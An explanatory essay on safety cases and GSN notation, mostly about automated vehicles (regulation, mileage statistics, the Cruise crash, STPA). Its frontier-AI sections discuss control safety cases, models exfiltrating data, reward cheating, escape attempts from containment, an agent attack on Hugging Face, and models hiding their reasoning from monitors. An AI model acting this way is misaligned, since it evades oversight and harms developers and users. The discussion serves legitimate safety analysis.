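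ISO 26262 requires a safety case for the electronic systems of ordinary road vehicles. According to the University of York, Part 10 of the first edition, which ISO replaced in 2018, mentions GSN as a suitable technique. Part 10 contains guidance, so a manufacturer can comply without drawing a GSN diagram. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more independent the assessor has to be, but even the most independent assessor may work for the manufacturer.

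### Legal duties for automated vehicles

None of the main legal regimes obliges a manufacturer to use GSN:

| Place | What the manufacturer supplies | Who checks it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A description of its safety case | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | Final since April 2026 |
| Countries applying the UN rules | A safety case with claims, arguments and evidence | An approval authority, or the manufacturer where national law allows self-certification | UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026; one of the two regulations is still open to objections |
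| European Union | Documents explaining why the design is safe | A national approval authority | In force since 2022, with later amendments |
| Great Britain | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The government | Act passed in 2024; full scheme planned for late 2027 |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised the state's autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. The rules open the state's roads to driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Robotaxi companies must still meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements.

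A manufacturer applying to the California DMV for a permit must submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the description must show how the evidence supports the case. The manufacturer need not send all the evidence, which the DMV thought might be too technical and voluminous. The DMV did not impose a particular standard, because no single one covers automated driving as a whole, but the manufacturer must state which standards and methods it used. In response to comments, the DMV removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because manufacturers have to keep refining the document for as long as the system exists.

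The DMV reviews the description and may consult outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It can also ask for information about particular incidents. If it has safety concerns, it can limit a fleet's size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles operate, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

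Before moving from driverless testing to deployment, most manufacturers must also complete 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads. Driving that distance without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that a vehicle crashes less often than about once every 17,000 miles, which would be a very poor record for a human driver. The mileage rule can therefore expose an unsafe system, but manufacturers have to rely mainly on the safety case's argument to show that a system is safe.

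The UN Economic Commission for Europe worked on the UN rules for a decade before its vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the safety case must show that the system can perform the entire driving task, and the manufacturer must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, meaning an organised way of running its safety work, and monitor the vehicles after release.

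The January 2026 draft of the UNECE global regulation on automated driving systems called for claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. These are the three elements of the CAE notation, although a GSN diagram could present them equally well. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

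The UN has two regulations because countries belong to two different treaties. Under one treaty, each country writes the global technical regulation into its own law and, as the security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*, can let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under the other, Regulation 185 would have countries recognise each other's approvals. The UN Secretary-General received the draft of Regulation 185 on 28 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Countries have six months from the notification to object, so the regulation cannot count as adopted before late January 2027.

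Authorities will also need to agree on what good evidence looks like. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules consistently. Without it, one authority could accept a simulation that another would reject. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international motoring federation, welcomed the regulations but called them the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

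The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently consolidated in March 2026, requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle to document its safety concept. The approval authority assesses the concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management and has the vehicle tested. The manufacturer's documents are close to a safety case in substance, even if it calls them something else.

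In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Trials already have a non-statutory code of practice, under which organisations should prepare a safety case and publish an abridged version.

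The United States has no equivalent federal duty, though the subject is on the federal road safety agency's agenda. In October 2026 the agency submitted a paper to the UN's working group on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the safety case among the paper's potential chapters.

### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Favarò and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, describe the approach of Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. The top claim is that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides the hazards into three layers:

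- architectural hazards, which come from the vehicle's equipment and software design;
- behavioural hazards, which come from how the system drives;
- operational hazards, which come from running the service.

Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, released its *Safety Case Framework* in 2021 as a tree of claims. The top one is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

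| Aurora's term | What Aurora claims |
|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is safe when everything works normally |
| Fail-safe | The vehicle is safe when something breaks |
| Continuously improving | The company finds possible safety problems and fixes them |
| Resilient | The vehicle is safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events |
| Trustworthy | The company deserves the confidence of the public and regulators |

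The two structures overlap a good deal. A camera failure would fall under Waymo's architectural layer and Aurora's fail-safe claim, and a badly judged turn would fall under Waymo's behavioural layer and Aurora's proficiency claim. Aurora also includes claims about the company alongside those about the truck. Hawkins and colleagues would probably move some of the company claims into a confidence argument, because they affect how much people can trust the evidence, not how safe the trucks are.

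Both frameworks concern real vehicles, but neither is a finished safety case. Readers can see which kinds of claim each company makes but can't trace them to the test reports. Waymo has published more about results, including studies that compare its crash rates with those of human drivers over tens of millions of miles. Outsiders can use these studies to check an important outcome, but they can't see the argument that led Waymo to release a particular version of its software. Aurora announced in 2025 that it had completed the safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. Its public framework shows what that case had to cover, but not how strong the evidence was for each claim.

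### An uncrewed aircraft over the Arctic

NASA had to persuade a regulator before it could fly uncrewed aircraft to study Arctic sea ice. *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations* (Berthold, Denney and colleagues, 2014) describes the safety case for these flights.

The main hazard was a collision with another aircraft. American aviation rules require pilots to see and avoid other traffic, which nobody could do from aboard an uncrewed aircraft. NASA proposed to watch the airspace with a radar on the ground and steer its aircraft away from anything the radar detected. The safety case had to show that this was an acceptable substitute for a pilot's eyes. The radar could miss a small aircraft, for example, or its operators could see one and warn the pilot on the ground too late.

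The team based the form of its safety case on the Federal Aviation Administration's policy for approving uncrewed flights, and the agency eventually approved the case. Berthold and colleagues believed this was the first civilian use of ground-based radar for this purpose in American airspace. The approval covered a specific operation in a remote area, so the team did not have to argue that the aircraft could fly safely anywhere. Its narrower claim was much easier to support than one about a car in a city.

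### How the method reached general-purpose AI

In 2024, researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Development includes training, so a developer might need a safety argument before there is a finished system to test.

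The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, took up the idea as a research programme. Goemans and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the institute, published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which deals with cyberattacks. They use the CAE notation. The top claim is that a model lacks the capabilities that would create an unacceptable cyber risk, and the developer supports it in four steps:

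1. Identify the ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm.
2. For each one, choose test tasks that a model capable of the harm could also do.
3. Design tests that give the model a fair chance of succeeding.
4. Show that the model fails them.

If H means that the model could contribute to a particular harm and T means that it can do the related task, the reasoning is

((H → T) ∧ ¬T) → ¬H

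where ¬ means "not". This inference is deductively valid, so all the doubt is in its premises. H → T is false if there is an easier route to the harm that does not need the tested skill. ¬T is false if the testers gave the model poor instructions or too little time. The whole argument also depends on the first step, because a harm that nobody identified has no test.

The template is a sketch for developers to fill in and does not describe a real model. It also stops working once a model passes the tests, and the developer then has to argue that something else keeps the risk acceptable. Korbak and colleagues (2025), some of them also at the institute, work through one such argument in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. Their model and deployment are hypothetical. The model might try to smuggle data out of the company using it, and they argue that safeguards would stop it.

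In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) aim to rethink the foundations of frontier AI safety cases, drawing on experience from other safety-critical industries. They describe the debate about these safety cases as nascent.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases before training

OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, call for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI describes a full safety case as "an aspirational north star" and doubts that one for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

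The guidelines followed several incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains, they have three technical parts:

| Safeguard | What OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and track whether it recognises that it is in a test |
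| Containment | Isolate the model, and have earlier versions of it try to break out so that engineers can close the gaps |
| Monitoring | Watch for misbehaviour as it happens, alert someone on call and pause the run before it causes harm |

OpenAI would have several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review each safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that any of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for releasing the model or using it inside the company.

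A safety argument must explain why the developer's safeguards, taken together, make the risk acceptable, which a list of good safeguards does not do by itself. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the list but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Records of these attempts would be useful evidence in the safety case, since repeated attempts to escape are a reason to doubt a model's alignment however well containment has worked.

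In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases into its development process. It reviews safety at each stage, and its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may take part. If OpenAI has introduced safety cases, arguments about real models now exist inside the company, whereas the September guidelines only described what such arguments should contain.

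OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others may still prevent harm. This argument depends on the layers failing independently, like the two lanes of the shutdown system. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors work better when a model writes out its intentions as it reasons. A model that learned to leave them out could look well aligned in tests and also be harder for the monitors to catch. Counting alignment tests and monitoring as independent protections would then overstate the system's safety.

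### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Two days before publishing that account, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says their work will complement its safety cases. Apollo plans to have six people inside the company for four months, and will assess four claims:

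- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection, because a clean record would be very weak evidence if subversive reasoning were undetectable. An author drawing this argument in GSN should put the claim about detection under the one about internal use, not in a separate strand, so that readers can see the dependence.

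Mowshowitz argues that the assessors' access falls short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers can learn that evidence is missing, though they may not be able to see what it is.

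### Whether outsiders can challenge the argument

York claims that GSN helps regulators understand and review safety arguments, and that the public ultimately benefits through safer systems. The driverless shuttle offers a test of the first claim. Suppose its manufacturer's application to California describes the argument about pedestrians. An expert at the DMV could question the argument's weakest step, the inference from detection in single frames to detecting a person in time, without seeing confidential data. If the description were less explicit, the expert might never notice that step.

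Suppose the manufacturer tested the detector on images that contained no children. The manufacturer might write only that the images "represent the people on the route". To find out that this was false, the expert would have to see the data, or at least know to ask for a breakdown by age. So an explicit argument makes the reasoning easier to challenge, but it helps much less in challenging the evidence unless the regulator uses its power to demand more information.

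Another difficulty is that developers who choose their own claims can set an undemanding target and then argue for it flawlessly. Waymo argues that the risk is not unreasonable and Aurora that its vehicles are acceptably safe, and each company initially defines its own terms. The UN rules restrict this freedom by fixing the overall claim and requiring the safety case to cover the whole task of driving. The prompts in UL 4600 make it harder to leave out an awkward subject. Neither sets a tolerable number of injuries, and a regulator that accepts the developer's figure without question skips the most important part of the review.

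Frontier AI developers have even more freedom. OpenAI, for example, wrote the guidelines for its own training safety cases, and its own managers approve them. OpenAI has also proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce these limits and what role governments would have. One suggested measure of capability is how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its models' scores on this measure, but it calculates them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

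Members of the public see the least of a safety case. UL 4600 does not require developers to show them any technical part of it, and the assessment report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some material secret, since a detailed account of how a monitor detects a misbehaving model could help someone evade it, and test results would interest competitors. These reasons apply less strongly to the safety case's claims. Regulators could publish each case's main claims, the objections their reviewers raised and the changes the developer made in response. Outsiders could then judge whether anyone had seriously challenged the argument, even if most of the evidence stayed confidential.

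## Why evidence about dynamic behaviour is hard to fit into the argument

Dynamic behaviour is what a system does over time as it responds to its surroundings and to other agents, which respond to it in turn. The safety cage on a factory press has hardly any, so if an inspector measures the gaps in the cage on Tuesday, they will almost certainly be the same on Wednesday. A driverless shuttle has a great deal, because what happens at each moment depends on what the shuttle and everyone around it did earlier. For example, when the shuttle slows for a crossing, a pedestrian who had meant to wait may step out, so the shuttle brakes harder and a cyclist behind it swerves.

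In GSN, the evidence for a claim about this behaviour is still a reference to something finished, such as a report on 200 track tests in March. The report describes what one version of the shuttle did on one track. The goal above it might be that the shuttle stops for anyone on or near a crossing, a claim that also covers icy mornings the following January. The author has to argue that the March results still apply then, but can easily forget to, because the arrow from goal to solution looks the same with or without that argument.

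### Safe parts in an unsafe loop

Authors often support a claim about a system with claims about its parts. This can go wrong when the parts affect each other. Suppose the shuttle has a camera that measures the shuttle's distance from the centre of its lane, and a controller that corrects the error ten times a second. The controller overcorrects, moving the shuttle back by 1.2 times the measured error. In tests with up-to-date measurements, a 10 cm error becomes 2 cm on the other side, then 0.4 cm, and soon disappears. The camera also passes its tests, which require it to report the position accurately within a tenth of a second.

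In the assembled shuttle, the controller therefore acts on a measurement that is one step old. If e is the error and t counts the steps,

e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2 × e(t−1)

From a steady 10 cm, the error now goes to −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1 and −25.5 cm. The shuttle swings further and further from side to side. Both parts meet their requirements, so a goal structure with one goal for each part would have true premises and a false conclusion. The author has to add a goal such as "The shuttle returns to its lane centre with the longest delay the camera can cause". The evidence would be a mathematical analysis of the whole loop and tests of the assembled shuttle.

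The loop can also include people outside the system. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo robotaxi onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles went round it safely, but a fifth collided with a pickup truck while trying to pass. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A safety case that addresses this hazard would need a goal about how other drivers respond when a robotaxi stops in a live lane, and evidence from traffic studies or earlier incidents.

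GSN doesn't allow a claim to support itself, but a goal can still describe a feedback loop in the machine. The rule causes difficulty only when two claims depend on each other. For example, suppose two shuttles pass on a narrow road, each programmed to leave its lane only if the other does. "Shuttle A stays in its lane" then depends on "Shuttle B stays in its lane", and the reverse. GSN doesn't allow both arrows, and the circular argument would be unsound anyway, because the shuttles' rules also allow both to leave their lanes at once.

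The author can remove the circle by bringing time into the claims. Let S(t) mean that both shuttles are in their lanes at step t. The argument becomes

(S(0) ∧ for every t, S(t) → S(t+1)) → for every t, S(t)

The shuttles start in their lanes, and if both are in their lanes at one step, nothing causes either to leave before the next. Each claim now relies only on what the other shuttle did one step earlier. The author needs one goal about where the shuttles start and another about what happens from one step to the next. A proof about the control software could support the second goal.

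Pedestrians are harder to handle this way because nobody can prove how they will behave. If they learn that the shuttle always stops, they may start stepping out later and closer to it. The author would need to claim that people on the route still behave much as they did in the tests, and support that claim with observations from months of service.

### What a simulator leaves out

Engineers simulate sequences of events that are too rare or dangerous to stage. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that testing a complete system may be feasible if engineers have high confidence in a realistic simulation. It treats road vehicles as a hard case because they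 interact continuously with a wide variety of environments.

Many simulations replay recorded traffic. This is a good way to test whether new software detects the same objects as the old software, but it is less useful for testing what happens when the new software drives differently. If the new software brakes earlier than the vehicle did in the recording, the recorded car behind cannot react and carries on as before. The simulator may report a crash that a real driver would have avoided, or miss one that a startled driver would have caused.

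The missing claim is that the simulator predicts what matters for this goal. For stopping distances, the author might claim that simulated and real distances differ by less than a metre, and cite pairs of simulated and track tests across the relevant speeds and road surfaces. Those tests would not show that the simulated pedestrians are realistic. Running the simulator for longer would not help either, because a simulator that contains no black ice will produce no crashes on black ice, however many miles it runs.

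### How many miles without a death

Driving on real roads avoids this problem, but serious accidents are so rare that vehicles must cover an enormous distance before we learn much about them. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless vehicles would have to drive.

Suppose r is the chance of a death in any one mile, and that it is the same for every mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of r or worse with 95% confidence, the vehicles must drive far enough that a fleet with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

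(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/r

After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so lowering the bound to that rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest case, since it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for more demanding questions and for more common events:

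| What the miles have to establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no events at all, that the rate is no worse than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a fleet 20% safer than human drivers really is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

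All the figures use 95% confidence. The mileages in the last row would give an 80% chance of passing the test to a fleet that is really 20% safer. A fleet only 5% safer would need to drive 215 billion miles to show that its death rate is lower. The human benchmark also changes. It was higher in 1994, at 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet that took decades to match the 2013 figure might by then be worse than ordinary cars.

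Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other kinds of evidence too. In a safety case, a mileage report alone therefore can't support a goal about deaths before the vehicles go into service, though it could support a goal about injuries as long as the vehicles and the roads stay the same.

### Counting what engineers already believe

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers knew before the vehicle drove its first mile. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, a probability for every possible death rate, which few engineers could justify. A prior chosen for convenience could determine the result, because there would be little or no accident data to correct it.

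Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In Zhao and colleagues' version, engineers might state only that they are 90% confident of having met a target rate, and that no vehicle's rate can be below some very low limit. Many distributions fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the test, so the answer does not depend on an optimistic choice.

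For a test without deaths, the worst case is simple. All the confidence that the target has been met sits exactly at the target, and all the doubt sits just above the highest acceptable rate, where a vehicle that is too dangerous is hardest to tell from a safe one. If θ is the initial confidence, ε the target and p the highest acceptable rate, the confidence after n miles is approximately

θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−(p − ε)n))

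In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human death rate and ε is one hundredth of p. Engineers who start 90% confident have odds of 9 to 1 and need odds of 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. The road test has to multiply their odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If they start only 10% confident, the test has to multiply their odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death. The RAND figure of 275 million miles is between the two.

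The saving therefore depends on a prior belief, held with 90% confidence, that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Confirming that claim by driving alone would take about 27.5 billion clean miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a fairly simple backup system that contains no learned component and can bring the vehicle safely to a stop. Engineers could verify such a system by established methods. But the backup can act only on dangers that something on board detects, and a safety case would need a separate goal and argument to justify the 90% confidence.

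The method does not always reduce the mileage a developer needs. Zhao and colleagues work through a case with 43 deaths, in which the aim is to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The standard calculation requires about 5 billion miles, and theirs requires 79 billion.

### When the conditions or the software change

The RAND calculation also assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, wrote in a mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Both the system and its use are likely to change over 275 million miles.

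Conditions can drift away from those in the tests even if the vehicle stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that drives in the same city in winter and summer. In its example, 14% of the situations the vehicle meets in winter are adverse, such as rain or poor visibility, compared with 9% in summer. If the vehicle fails once in 1,000 adverse situations and once in 100,000 ordinary ones, its overall failure rate is about 99 in a million in summer and 149 in a million in winter. If the safety case allows 100 in a million, the vehicle meets the limit in summer but exceeds it in winter with the same software.

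To use the summer results in winter, the author would have to claim that winter conditions are no worse than summer ones. Weather records and traffic counts could often support such a claim, but here they would refute it, so the author would have to collect winter evidence or restrict the shuttle to summer.

Evidence is easier to carry over from winter to summer, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate how much of it still counts. They assume 80% confidence that the vehicle meets a target of one failure in 10,000 situations in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They want to show that the vehicle fails in no more than one summer situation in 1,000. For this purpose, a thousand winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 in summer. The benefit levels off as winter driving increases, because more of it cannot remove the 10%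 chance that summer is more dangerous. They chose these numbers to illustrate the method, and they leave the question of how to derive the 90% from a comparison of the seasons for later work.

Software updates raise the same problem. After each one, the author needs a claim that the new version is no more dangerous than the old, supported by repeated tests and an analysis of what changed. That claim is easier to support for a one-line fix to braking code than for a retrained neural network, which may respond differently to images unrelated to the reason for retraining.

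Zhao and colleagues treat a new version and a new city in the same way. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the engineers had the strong initial belief described above. To restore 95% confidence that the death rate is no worse than the human one, the new version needs:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
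| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a doubt of one in a hundred, the new version needs 19 million miles of driving. A company that drove 50 million miles a quarter would take about five weeks to cover that distance, so it would never catch up if it released new software every month. In the 80% row, the new version needs more than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch, because the calculation for the old version started with a 90% belief that it met the target, while the calculation for the new one uses only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. Engineers with separate grounds for confidence in the new version should state them.

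### Waymo's record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, which is the largest published record and almost reaches the RAND figure. Compared with its estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, it had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58).

The RAND argument needs more than a further four million miles, because the record includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a news report that draws on federal crash records, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo, falling into the road and being hit by another car. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the death still counts because the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises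 the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and any others would raise it further. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to give separate statistics for fatal crashes.

The evidence about injuries is much stronger, and it doesn't come only from the company. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic reports that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than human drivers', but that its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher.

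These results cover several years, during which the software and the areas served have changed. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the vehicles drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. A safety case author could cite the results as strong evidence that the service has been safer than human driving on those streets. To apply them to next month's software, or to a city with snow, the author would need the claims about change described above.

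Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle. This is fair to the human drivers, because police crash figures leave out cars that nobody hit. But it excludes the kind of harm seen near the Golden Gate Bridge, where a robotaxi stops in a bad place and other vehicles collide trying to avoid it. A safety case that relied on the crash rate alone would have no evidence about this hazard.

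### The Cruise collision

A single crash can show more about a sequence of actions than a rate does. On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a woman on the crossing and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but ran her over and stopped. A moment later it pulled forward to get out of the traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

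Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software normally responded to a side impact by pulling over, so that the robotaxi would not block the road.

Most of what the robotaxi did would look reasonable on a list of required behaviours. It braked when somebody appeared in front of it, stopped after a collision and then tried to clear the lane. Pulling over is often safer after a minor bump, since a stationary car may cause another crash. Here, pulling over was disastrous because of what had happened a few seconds earlier. The author of a safety case could have written a goal for each behaviour, supported each goal with successful tests and still missed the danger.

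In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, who helped to develop UL 4600, analysed the reports of the whole sequence of events, starting before the robotaxi touched anyone. He thinks automated vehicles should recognise and respond to an accident developing nearby, as a careful driver would on seeing a pedestrian in trouble in the next lane. He also argues that after a collision they need to know accurately where everyone is before they move. He criticises the idea that a vehicle can always reduce the risk with a standard manoeuvre such as pulling over, because the right action depends on the situation.

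The missing claim might read, "After any collision, the vehicle stays still until it has established that nobody is underneath or against it". To support it, engineers would need to test complete sequences rather than collision detection alone, using dummies on the ground and deliberate errors in how the software classifies the impact. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

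### Modelling the control loop first

Nancy Leveson's answer to this kind of accident is to change the hazard analysis. She treats safety as a control problem. Accidents happen when a system fails to enforce limits on its own behaviour, which can occur even if every part works as specified. Her method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which she and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018):

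1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the control actions that could be unsafe, and when.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For pulling over after a collision, they might produce:

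| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The vehicle does not do it | It stays in a fast lane and another car hits it |
| The vehicle does it | Somebody is underneath |
| It does it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It moves before checking all round |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It stops halfway across a cycle lane |

The fourth step would be to ask why a robotaxi might pull over with somebody underneath. One answer is that its internal record of the situation is wrong, as when the software registers a side impact after the vehicle hits somebody in front. Another is that no sensor covers the area beneath the vehicle. These answers lead directly to design requirements.

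Such a table is easy to fill in after the accident. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found the same causes of accidents and many more, often involving software and no component failure. They advocate the method, and a longer list of causes does not by itself show that it prevents accidents. But unlike a list of component failures, STPA makes an analyst consider an action together with its circumstances.

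STPA also differs from GSN in purpose, since engineers use it to discover what could go wrong and use GSN to argue that they have dealt with it. An author could turn each unsafe control action into a goal and cite the control structure as context. But if the author divides the argument by component before looking for hazards, hazards that arise between components may have no obvious place in it. SACE avoids some of this problem by starting from the system's decisions.

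### Limits of the notation and limits of the evidence

Some of the difficulties would shrink if the same argument were written in prose, which suggests that they come partly from GSN. GSN's arrows show support but not order, delay or feedback, so a reader cannot see from the shape of a diagram that one action follows another. A paragraph can describe the Cruise events in order, and an engineer's block diagram can show the lane-keeping loop.

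The other difficulties would remain if the argument were written in prose instead of GSN. A fleet would still need 275 million failure-free miles, a simulator that doesn't model ice would be no better as evidence, and an old test would be no more relevant to new software. Chen and colleagues note that GSN gives little guidance on whether evidence is good enough, and that the same can be true of other notations such as CAE.

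Defenders of GSN can also reply that the text inside the boxes can express almost anything. A goal can include a time limit, such as "The shuttle begins to brake within half a second of detecting a person", or describe a process, such as engineers reviewing every unexpected stop within a day. Context can refer to a block diagram of the control loop. The Assurance Case Working Group describes GSN as a generic language for arguments on any subject, so its rules don't limit an author to static facts.

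In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) go further and make such claims readable by software by adding labels to the text of GSN goals. One label marks a goal whose evidence will arrive only in operation. Others attach a runtime monitor to the goal or set a minimum level of confidence, such as 0.95, below which engineers must review the goal. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store and slows down or halts as the radiation rises. So far they have carried out only the design stage, in which software regenerates part of the GSN argument when a specification or a verification result changes.

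This reply succeeds as a defence of the notation, because an author can use GSN to state that a shuttle's behaviour stays within limits over time, and even which measurement would show otherwise. But GSN helps the author much less in noticing that such a claim is needed, as with the missing switch in the shutdown system.

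## How an argument is revised when the system changes or operating data arrive

A developer normally writes a safety case before the system enters service, so much of the argument relies on predictions. Kelly and McDermid thought a safety case would almost inevitably need updating, even if the system and the regulations stayed the same, because engineers would have to reconcile their predictions with experience. British standards of the 1990s required operators to revise their safety cases but gave little advice on how.

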